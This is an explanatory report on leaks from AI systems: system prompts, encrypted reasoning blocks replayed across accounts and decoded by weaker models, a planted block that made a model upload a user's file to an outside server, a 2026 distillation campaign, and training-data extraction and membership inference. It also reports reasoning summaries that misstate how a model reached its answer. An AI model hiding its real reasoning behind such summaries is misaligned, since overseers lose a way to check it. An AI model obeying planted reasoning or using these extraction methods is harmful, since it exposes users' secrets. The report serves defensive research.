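### Keeping secrets out of the system prompt

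Developers often add an instruction to the system prompt telling the model not to reveal it. The model usually complies, because its training rewards following instructions. But the instruction is text in the same token sequence as the user's message, and a user can keep trying new messages until one gets the model to reveal the prompt. With an access control, by contrast, a program checks who is asking and doesn't fetch the data unless that person has a right to it.

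A hidden prompt can also leak when the model obeys instructions to keep it secret. *Better Language Model Inversion*, the 2025 paper that found log-probabilities still leaking from an OpenAI API, presents a method for reconstructing hidden prompts from those probabilities. In one test, the method recovered 60% of prompts exactly, compared with 17% for earlier methods.

*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes a leak that needs no probabilities. Green put a secret byte, a string of eight binary digits, into an application's system prompt and told the model never to disclose it. The model refused his requests for the byte. He then gave it a task that took little reasoning if a particular digit was 0 and a great deal if it was 1, with the same visible answer either way. Both the length of the hidden reasoning and the time the model took to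 reply revealed the digit. He ran 80 trials, ten for each digit. The method is slow, and Green calls the test absurd, but anyone with a chat window can time a reply. A filter that checks the model's answers for secrets would miss this leak, because the secret never appears in them.

Green also tried to extract the providers' own system prompts through their APIs. He concluded that the models have no system prompt when accessed this way, although they readily produced plausible fake ones. A tester therefore has to compare any "leaked" prompt with the real text. The tester can do this by putting a long random string in the prompt and searching the answers for it, since the model could not produce the string by chance.

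The safest rule is to write a system prompt as if customers will read it. In the pharmacy example, the password for the prescription database belongs in the pharmacy's own software, which should fetch only the record of the customer who has logged in. That record can go into the prompt, because the customer is entitled to see it. An instruction to show prescriptions only to the right patient is not a safeguard if the model has access to everyone's prescriptions. If the prompt contains no passwords or access rules, a leak might still embarrass the pharmacy by revealing which products it promotes, but it would not expose a patient.

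### Why providers return reasoning in encrypted form

Developers can't apply this rule to reasoning traces, because the model writes them and may include anything useful for the task, such as a password or a customer's address.

Providers hide reasoning traces mainly because competitors can train on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists reasoning among the most urgent targets of unauthorised distillation. Traces can also contain dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer. In one test by Panfilov and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 advised car makers on preventing theft in its answer, while its hidden reasoning described the methods thieves use.

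Even so, the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send the full trace to the customer as encrypted text. Many API conversations have no lasting session on the provider's server, so the customer's software keeps the transcript and sends it back with each new question. Without the reasoning in that transcript, the model would lose track of what it had worked out earlier in a long task. Green notes that this arrangement also suits customers who have chosen a mode where the provider keeps none of their data.

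The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption. The provider encrypts the trace with a secret key and calculates a tag, a short code that depends on the key and on every character of the encrypted text. When the block comes back, the server recalculates the tag and rejects the block if the two tags differ. Without the key, nobody can read the trace or change it undetected. Green tried many alterations, and the servers rejected them all.

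An unaltered block keeps a valid tag even if someone pastes it into a different conversation, so a valid tag does not prove that the block came from that conversation. Encryption also leaves the approximate length of the trace visible and can't stop the model from repeating the text once the server has decrypted it.

Cryptographers have a standard answer to the problem of misplaced blocks. They include the context in the calculation of the tag:

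tag = MAC(*K*, context, encrypted text)

Here *K* is the secret key, and MAC (message authentication code) is the function that produces the tag. The context might consist of the customer's account, the name of the model and a digital fingerprint of the conversation so far. The server fills in the current context when it checks the tag, so a block copied from elsewhere fails the check even if nobody has altered it.

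### Blocks that worked in other people's conversations

In May 2026, Green reported that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unaltered reasoning blocks in the wrong order, in a different session and in a different customer's account. OpenAI also accepted one model's blocks in requests to another model. He inferred that each company probably protected all its customers' reasoning with one key.

Green also tested whether an accepted block affected the model. After a model reasoned about a social security number in one session, he replayed the encrypted block in a new session on another account, and the model there produced the same number unprompted. But when he had told the original model to keep the data to itself, the model in the new session mostly kept it secret too. He thought the results were modest and reported them to both companies. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them. Anthropic saw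 no security implications but said it might change its documentation to warn developers.

Panfilov and colleagues tested the APIs in early July and found a much more effective method. Providers heavily train their strongest models not to disclose their reasoning, but their cheaper models are often easier to persuade. The researchers gave blocks from strong models to weaker models from the same provider, and the weaker models wrote out the reasoning as ordinary text. This worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The strong model never received a suspicious request, so a provider monitoring only that model would have noticed nothing. Among the Claude models tested, only Fable 5 produced blocks that no other model could read, which suggests that Anthropic already had a way to prevent one model from reading another's blocks.

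Panfilov and colleagues didn't have the original traces, so they could not check the recovered text word for word. Instead, they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens reported by the API, using 120 programming problems per model. The median recovered trace was as long as the original, and 82% to 89% of traces, depending on the provider, were within 5% of the original length. Invented reasoning would be unlikely to match so closely, though equal length doesn't prove equal wording. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries that customers normally see. Decoding 10,000 traces would have cost roughly $720.

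### Personal data that users could not remove

So far the provider is the main victim. But developers often publish complete records of their sessions with AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), and these records can include the encrypted blocks. Because the blocks worked in any account, a stranger could download and decode them.

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, decoded 315,320 blocks, and used a language model to flag private information in them. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained any, but because a session can have dozens of blocks, 328 sessions (4.9%) leaked at least one sensitive item. Some sessions came from benchmarks with invented people, so the researchers counted items from real user sessions separately. They found 704 distinct items in these, including 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 130 names and 36 postal addresses.

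Of those 704 items, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible chat. The model may have taken them from its stored memory of the user, or the user may have deleted them from the visible text before publishing it. Some leaks happened because a user asked the agent to anonymise a session. The model reread the history and listed, in its hidden reasoning, the values it had to remove. That list remained in the reasoning block after the values were gone from the visible text.

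Even a careful user could not have found these items, because software that searches for names and passwords needs readable text, and only the provider had the key. The user could delete a whole block but could not inspect or edit it. The 4.9% figure comes from sessions that people chose to publish, so it is weak evidence of how common such data is elsewhere. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more, which seems likely, since people are less careful with records they don't plan to share.

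The encryption also hid harmful instructions from users. In another experiment, the researchers created a block in which a model had reasoned that it should back up presentations to an outside server. They placed the block in an unrelated conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a slide. The script added the slide and uploaded the presentation to that server. The same thing could happen to someone who resumes a stranger's published session, with nothing suspicious in the text they can read.

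In *I v. Finland*, the hospital's weak security exposed a patient's records to her colleagues. Here, a security measure meant to protect the provider's reasoning put users at risk, because it hid their own data from them and left it accessible to strangers. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that such a design offers "neither privacy nor security".

### Repairs and what they cost

A provider can stop sending the blocks and instead keep each trace on its own server, giving the customer a random reference number to send back with the next question. Panfilov and colleagues consider this a robust fix, though it requires more storage and a more complicated API. It also weakens privacy, because the provider's database now holds the reasoning and any personal data in it, which customers who choose a zero-retention mode want to avoid.

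Deleting the reasoning after each answer avoids both kinds of storage, and several providers already support this. But the model then has to work without its earlier reasoning, which matters most in long tasks.

Providers that want to keep sending blocks can bind them to their context. Binding a block to the account that produced it protects users' privacy, because strangers can't decode published logs. But a customer can still extract reasoning from their own blocks by giving them to a weaker model, and stopping that requires binding each block to the conversation and the model as well. A provider worried only about copying might overlook the account, while one worried only about its users' privacy might bind blocks only to the account.

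Tight binding causes trouble for honest developers, who often shorten a long conversation or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, if a developer's software changes part of a conversation with GPT-6.2, even by replacing old messages with a summary, OpenAI's API discards the reasoning that followed that part. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which takes longer and costs more, and its answers may get worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and to use OpenAI's own tool when they need to shorten a conversation.

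*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, describes similar changes at Anthropic. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the model's conversation history, and older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. Only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some developers had to rewrite their software because of these changes.

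Users can protect themselves by removing every reasoning block before they share a log. But then nobody can resume the session with the model's earlier reasoning intact, and users sometimes share logs for that purpose. Removing the blocks also doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded. Panfilov and colleagues report that the providers have since blocked their attacks, but still advise users to treat anything the model reasoned about in a shared log as disclosed, which for passwords and API keys means replacing them.

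None of these repairs makes the reasoning fully secret. The model still has to read its earlier traces, so someone may get it to repeat them within the original conversation. Providers therefore also train models to refuse such requests. In addition, they use classifiers, which are separate models that check questions for extraction attempts and answers for leaked reasoning. OpenAI's classifiers also check the data that a model passes to outside tools, since reasoning could leak that way without appearing in the answer.

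Classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic puts its rate of such errors below 0.1%, according to 许, and has charged for blocked requests since 24 September 2026. At that rate, a customer who sends a million legitimate requests could pay for up to 1,000 that were blocked. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's report gives no error rate.

### OpenAI's July 2026 case

While Panfilov and colleagues were running their tests, others were already exploiting the weakness on a large scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation to extract protected reasoning from OpenAI's models. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out. OpenAI stressed that the operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored user conversations, neither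 of which was necessary to exploit the weakness.

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation. OpenAI did not say how many of the prompts succeeded. OpenAI called the method novel, although Green had reported the underlying fault by the end of May. He had not shown how to extract secrets with it reliably, which may explain why his report got little attention. Still, a provider that had bound its blocks to accounts and conversations in June would have been much better prepared.

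OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution, so outsiders can't check it. The company told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed an earlier campaign to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of that campaign. This makes OpenAI's account more plausible, but Anthropic competes with Moonshot and was judging a different set of requests.

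Kimi-K3's own output provides a different kind of evidence. Panfilov and colleagues gave the model the opening words of decoded Claude Opus 4.8 reasoning and let it continue. Its later reasoning and visible answers shifted towards Claude's style, and in some cases matched Claude's text almost word for word. On one physics problem, Kimi-K3 began its answer with the same heading as Claude and nearly the same first sentence. Without the Claude opening, it answered in a different style. Any language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so the stronger evidence is that Panfilov and colleagues saw no comparable effect in models such as Inkling.

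The Stack's *Stolen valor* described the research as a sign that Moonshot might have found a way to take reasoning from leading American models. The result fits that explanation, but Kimi-K3 might also have learned the style from Claude's visible answers or from Claude's writing on the public web. The July campaign is an unlikely source, because Moonshot published its paper on Kimi-K3 that month. Panfilov and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

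### How far extraction has fallen

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes the company's newer defences. 日本時事新聞 reports the results of tests in which OpenAI had six AI models play the attacker, adapting their approach to the replies they received and seeing only what an outside customer would see. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards it had at its September release, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

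The drop is very large, but the test changed both the model and its safeguards, so it can't show which helped more. The figures are also averages over the six attackers, and a real campaign would use whichever method worked best. With 16,000 attempts, an average success rate of 54.0% would yield 8,640 traces, and 0.2% would yield 32. Those 32 traces are probably too few to train a model on, but they could still contain somebody's password.

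Anthropic instead measured real attacks, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. 日本時事新聞 specifies that the figure covers reasoning extracted through Anthropic's own platform, so it excludes Claude models accessed through other companies. A provider can also count only the extraction it detects.

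### Whether customers should see the reasoning

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. When an agent works on its own for a long time, mistakes often show first in its reasoning. A customer who sees only its actions may not notice the problem until the agent has deleted something.

Providers offer summaries instead, but these can mislead. Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, though they give no count. On one competition problem, the summary showed Claude Opus 4.8 working through the geometry, but in the decoded reasoning the model began by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer, before trying to solve it. A customer using the summary to check whether the model had really solved the problem would have been misled. Some of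 the decoded reasoning from OpenAI's models was barely legible, so full access would not always have helped either.

The providers reply that hiding reasoning protects the public as well as their business. A competitor that copies a model's skill in finding software flaws may not copy the safeguards that stop it from helping criminals. 日本時事新聞 reported an OpenAI experiment that tested models on exploiting known software flaws. With the largest allowance for reasoning, a model trained on full reasoning traces scored 36.0%, against 26.2% for one trained on summaries. With a small allowance, the model trained on summaries did better, by 18.0% to 13.6%.

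*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on this defence. In its experiments, the copier trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Data that anyone could easily get from current APIs then improved reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. OpenAI's models had received only a little reinforcement learning, and its tests covered cybersecurity, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. If the finding by Javaheri and colleagues holds more widely, customers are losing a way to check the model, while a determined copier is only delayed and can catch up with more training.

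Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Competitors would gain less from seeing it, and many more people could study how the models reason. Customers could also find and remove their personal data from a log before sharing the log. This would not help a company that depends on the newest model. For now, that company has to rely on what it can record itself, such as the files its agent opened and the commands it ran. It can also require a person's approval before the agent takes an irreversible action.

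## Testing whether a model reveals the data it was trained on

The personal data in the leaked reasoning blocks came from users' own sessions. A model can also reveal details about people who have never used it, if those details were in its training data. Testers look for this in two main ways. In an extraction test, they try to make the model reproduce training text. In a membership test, they try to work out whether a record they already have was in the training data.

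### Why models memorise

Training repeatedly adjusts a language model's weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the next token of each training text. The model can often predict that token from general patterns. For example, it can predict that "sincerely" will follow "Yours" at the end of a letter it has never seen. The digits of a phone number follow no such pattern, so the model can only predict them by storing them.

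A model is more likely to memorise a text that is repeated in its training data, because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which memorisation grew with the logarithm of the number of copies and of the model's size. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore increases memorisation about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

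In their own tests, larger models completed more email addresses correctly. They gave three models, all trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, the 200 tokens that came before each address. The model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 267 of 4,695 addresses correctly, the 2.7-billion model completed 442, and the 6-billion model completed 726, or about 15%.

Unusual records are also at risk, even if they appear only once. If only one patient in a medical model's training data has a certain combination of conditions, the model can learn about that combination only from that patient's record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that some memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy. A provider that prevented all memorisation might therefore make its model worse for people with unusual cases.

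### Measuring extraction

In the standard extraction test, the tester gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues with exactly the other 50. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, and a model is extremely unlikely to match that many by chance. The tester usually makes the model pick the most likely token at every step, so the result is the same each time.

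A single attempt of this kind can miss text that the model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the first 36 tokens of the continuation matched the training text. The correct 37th token ranked only second among the model's predictions, so the continuation diverged from the training text and the test recorded a failure. But many services choose tokens partly at random, and under those conditions the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage on each attempt.

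Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability *q* that one attempt succeeds. All of *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the number of attempts needed to succeed at least once with probability *p* is:

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 16.2%, 14 attempts give a 90% chance of success, but when *q* is 1 in 10,000, the same chance requires about 23,000 attempts. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate *q* without making any attempts, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn. The researchers checked this on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the results matched the formula.

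The provider still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A high *q* is harmless for a common phrase, but even a low *q* is dangerous for a credit card number, because a thief can try many candidates and keep the one that works. Limiting queries makes this harder, but the people behind the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

The 50-token test is also poorly suited to personal data, because an email address or phone number is only a few tokens long. A model could have memorised thousands of phone numbers and still pass a test that counts only exact matches of 50 tokens, so personal details need a separate test.

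### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered personal details word for word from GPT-2. Chatbots later made such tests harder, because they are trained to hold a conversation and don't readily continue a text from the middle. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that a simple, repetitive request could make ChatGPT abandon its usual behaviour and produce training text, including one passage of more than 4,000 characters. This showed that chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it from the model. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used.

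Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether newer commercial models would reproduce whole books. In August and September 2025, they gave each of four models, all since superseded, the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. If a model refused at the start, they sent many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

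| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The shares include only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none could continue it. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking of how much the models have memorised.

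Harry Potter was an extreme case. The researchers tried 13 books, and chose most of them because *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) had found that the open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94% of each of four books, but most attempts across the four models recovered 10% or less.

The safeguards varied. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they started again at each chapter and repeated requests that the model had refused. The refusals had made the model appear to remember less than it did. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted material sometimes caused empty replies, and the researchers found ways to make these less frequent. They notified all four companies in September 2025, but the method still worked on some of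 the systems in December.

### What books can show about personal data

The book results show that a commercial model can store long passages and that refusals and filters don't reliably prevent it from reproducing them. These results, including the 95.8% figure, can't be used to estimate how often a model would reveal personal details such as phone numbers, because a famous novel appears online in many copies and quotations, while a patient's letter may appear only once.

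A filter that blocks copyrighted text may not protect personal details. A provider can compare answers with a library of published books, but to check for personal details the same way, it would need a database of everyone's phone numbers and addresses, which would itself be a serious privacy risk.

Nazare and colleagues tested whether models reveal personal details, using email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles that automatic collection had added to the Pile. They gave each model the English text that came before the detail, then a faithful translation of it into French, Italian, Spanish or German. The table compares GPT-J 6B, which trained mainly on English, with the multilingual Qwen2.5 7B.

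| Details recovered | Email addresses (of 4,695) | Phone numbers (of 3,000) | Twitter handles (of 9,005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, English text | 726 | 495 | 1,020 |
| GPT-J, Spanish translation | 108 | 21 | 444 |
| Qwen2.5, English text | 328 | 285 | 591 |
| Qwen2.5, Spanish translation | 227 | 61 | 440 |

With the Spanish translation, Qwen2.5 produced 69% as many correct email addresses as in English, while GPT-J produced 15% as many. The researchers searched the web for a sample of their translations and found no exact matches, so the Spanish text was probably not in the models' training data. A provider that tests a multilingual model only in English could therefore miss a safeguard that fails in Spanish.

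For the multilingual models, changing the wording mattered more than changing the language. When the researchers paraphrased the English text, these models recovered only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and handles. An attacker therefore needs something close to the original text, and someone who has the original page usually has the phone number too. The danger is more realistic when the page's owner has since removed the number, or when the text is a standard form whose wording an attacker can guess.

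Most of the details the models produced were wrong. When given the Spanish text, Qwen2.5 wrote an email address in 3,114 cases, and 227 of these (7%) were correct. An attacker would have to check each address, and people whose addresses the model produced by mistake might get unwanted messages.

Some of the correct answers may also have been guesses. A model can infer many work email addresses from a name and an employer, and a Twitter handle often appears elsewhere on the same page. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, so correct ones are the strongest evidence of memorisation here. A tester can measure the effect of guessing by giving the same text to a model that never trained on it.

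### Working out whether a record was in the training data

The simplest membership test uses the model's loss, a number that is low when the model gives a text a high probability. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the tester guesses that records with a low loss were part of it. This guess can be wrong because some texts are easy to predict anyway. For example, a model will have a low loss on "Happy birthday to you" whether or not it trained on a particular birthday card that says it.

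The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues developed in their 2021 paper, corrects for this by asking what loss to expect for each record:

1. The tester trains many reference models similar to the target, each on a random half of a dataset, so that about half of them train on the record in question.
2. The tester measures the loss on this record in every reference model.
3. The tester fits one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on the record and another to the losses from models that didn't.
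4. The tester measures the target model's loss on the record and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Suppose the loss on a record averages 2.0 in models that trained on it and 3.0 in models that didn't, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.2, that value is about 6.5 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second, which is evidence that the target trained on the record. The tester counts the record as a member of the training data if this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

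Much of the argument over this method is about how to score it. Carlini and colleagues first tried the simple loss test on an image classifier and got 60% of the answers right, where guessing would get 50%. But of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the test rated most likely to have been in the training data, only 48% had been. The test was better at recognising pictures that the model had not trained on, so it couldn't identify any training picture with confidence.

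Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. In the paper's example, one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. The paper therefore recommends setting a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members that the attack wrongly calls members) and reporting the true positive rate (the share of members it finds). Measured this way, the paper's attack found about ten times as many members as earlier ones.

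Even an attack with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false hits. Suppose 1,000 people on a list of 1,000,000 were in the training data, and an attack finds 5% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly names 50 people and wrongly names 999, which is 0.1% of the other 999,000. Fewer than 5% of the people it names were in the training data.

The same attack is much more dangerous when the attacker starts with a short list of likely members. If half of 1,000 candidates are members, the attack correctly names 25 people and wrongly names 0.5 on average, so about 98% of the people it names are members. A hospital's model might therefore be fairly safe from someone searching a whole city's population but not from an employer who already suspects that certain staff were patients there.

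### Why early results on language models were unsound

For several years, researchers reported fairly successful membership tests on large language models. Many summarised their results with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test, and some studies reported values of about 0.8.

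The problem was how researchers chose the non-members. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers used dates. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. But older and newer articles also differ in topics and vocabulary. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier, using only which words an article contained and not the language model, found 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%. This was far more than the best published attack found. The attacks may therefore have largely been detecting the age of an article.

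Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They traced apparent successes to differences between the training texts and the texts they were compared with, such as date. They attributed the weak results to the models having seen an enormous amount of text only once or a few times, and to overlap between the two groups of texts, since a new article may repeat sentences from an old one.

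These attacks didn't use reference models, because training even one large language model is expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the stronger likelihood-ratio attack would do better. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target was trained once on each text and on the total amount of text that a standard rule recommends for its size. The AUC reached 0.753 for a model with 140 million parameters that was trained on much less text than the rule recommends, also once on each text. Larger models weren't always more exposed under the standard rule. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million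 parameters and 0.553 for the largest.

Texts were much easier to recognise when the model had been trained on them twice. When the researchers trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Longer texts, texts with rarer words and texts used late in training also tended to be easier to recognise.

An attack can recognise a text from the training data even when extracting that text from the model is impractical. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of them, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A low extraction rate is therefore weak evidence that outsiders can't tell who was in the data.

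Two benchmarks from 2026 use better comparisons. Wang and colleagues used copies of open models saved partway through training on randomly ordered texts. Texts from before that point are members and later ones are non-members, so the two groups differ only by chance. None of the six published attacks they tried did significantly better than guessing on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They did not try the likelihood-ratio attack because it would have required too much computation.

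*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and also covered the later stages of training. The researchers matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. Two of their 18 attacks tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of these simply compares the loss on a text with the text's compressed file size. It averaged only 0.59 on text from the first and longest stage of training. Its average was higher for the middle stage, at 0.78, mainly because selected maths problems were much easier to recognise than other data.

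Even 0.59 may be slightly too high, because Shi and colleagues removed non-members that shared many phrases with the training data, which could make the remaining ones easier to distinguish from it. When they deliberately mismatched members and non-members, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the gap between the best attack and guessing.

A whole collection of records is easier to test than a single one. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes work that combines weak evidence from many items. For example, an attack that is right 51% of the time is nearly useless against one person, but over 40,000 independent records it would be right about 20,400 times. That is 400 more than expected from guessing and very unlikely to be luck. A newspaper could use such a test to find out whether a developer had trained on its archive. It would also need a comparable set of articles that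 the developer had not used, because small differences in style between the two sets would add up too and could be mistaken for evidence of training.

### Models fine-tuned on private data

Organisations often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small collection of their own data. This carries a higher risk of revealing the data than the original training, because the model typically goes through the collection several times and each record makes up a larger part of it. An attacker may also have the original model, which is often free to download, and can use it as a reference without training any models.

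Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compare the two models' losses on every token of a text. They divide the text into short overlapping stretches and count how many suggest that the text was in the training data. Averaging the differences over the whole text works poorly because fine-tuning also teaches the model the jargon of the field. For example, a model fine-tuned on medical notes gets better at predicting drug names in any medical notes, including those it wasn't trained on.

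The method averaged an AUC of 0.839 across 11 datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of the members of the training data. At that rate, if half the people on an attacker's list were in the training data, about 94% of the people flagged would be members.

The attack requires the loss for every token of the submitted text. Anyone who has downloaded the fine-tuned model can calculate these losses, and Chen and colleagues note that some common serving software can return the probabilities needed to calculate them. An organisation that runs such software can block this particular attack by switching off access to those probabilities for outside users.

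Results can also vary between training runs. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports a test on a small model fine-tuned on clinical notes. The best attack had an AUC of 0.88 in the first run, but 0.83 in two others that differed only in their random starting values. Testing one run could therefore give a misleading idea of the risk in another.

Membership in a small private training set also usually reveals more about a person, because the people in it often have something sensitive in common, such as a diagnosis. Someone who learns that a model was trained on a public web page learns little about the page's author.

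### Reconstructing faces and stored text

Model inversion, which produced the recognisable faces in the 2015 experiments, is most dangerous when all the records in a group belong to one person. A tester should look for such groups first, for example in a system that recognises individual employees by face or voice.

A similar risk affects embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Many assistants use them to search documents. The pharmacy might store an embedding of every customer letter so that its assistant can find letters about similar problems. An attacker who has stolen the embeddings and can use the same embedding software can guess a letter's text, embed the guess, and revise it until its embedding is close to the stolen one.

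The pharmacy should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the letters, and delete both when a customer asks it to remove a letter. It can test the risk by giving someone the embeddings of invented letters and asking them to recover the names and medicines.

### How to run a privacy test

A first check that needs little compute is to compare the model's average loss on its training data with its average loss on similar data it has not seen. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of these losses was strongly related to the success of the likelihood-ratio attack. A much higher loss on the unseen data is a warning sign. But because the ratio uses averages, individual records may still be at risk even when the two losses are close.

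Next, the tester can plant invented records in the training data. For the pharmacy, these might be 400 fictional customers, each with a random six-digit code. A coin toss decides whether each record goes into the training data. Because the split is random, the two groups don't differ systematically in date or style, as the groups in the early benchmarks did. The tester can include some records once and others 10 or 100 times to see how quickly repetition increases the risk.

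After training, the tester ranks all possible codes by the probability that the model gives them after a fictional customer's name. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, give the formula for a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

There are 1,000,000 six-digit codes. The planted code's exposure is about 19.9 if it comes first in the list and 1 if it comes halfway down. The codes left out of training show what exposure to expect by chance.

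Planted records expose no real person, but the tester has to add them before training, so this method can't assess a finished model. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) also note in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that real records may be more or less exposed than planted ones. The tester therefore needs to test real records too, starting with those most likely to stand out, such as records of patients with rare conditions, very long records and records that appear several times. This work should stay inside the system that already holds the data, because the reference models may memorise the same records.

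The test results should cover the most exposed people as well as the average. Jälkö and colleagues cite a study by Aerni and colleagues in which an attack identified 4% of the training set's members on average, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but succeeded up to 99.9% of the time for some individual records. Publishing only the 4% would hide a near-certain leak for some people. A leak affecting one person can matter legally, since the court in *I v. Finland* found a violation over a single patient's record.

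To measure this properly, the tester has to set a separate threshold for each record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that early attacks used the same threshold for every record and that adjusting the threshold for each record makes the attacks much stronger. A shared threshold also gives different people different false positive rates, which can make the wrong defence look better.

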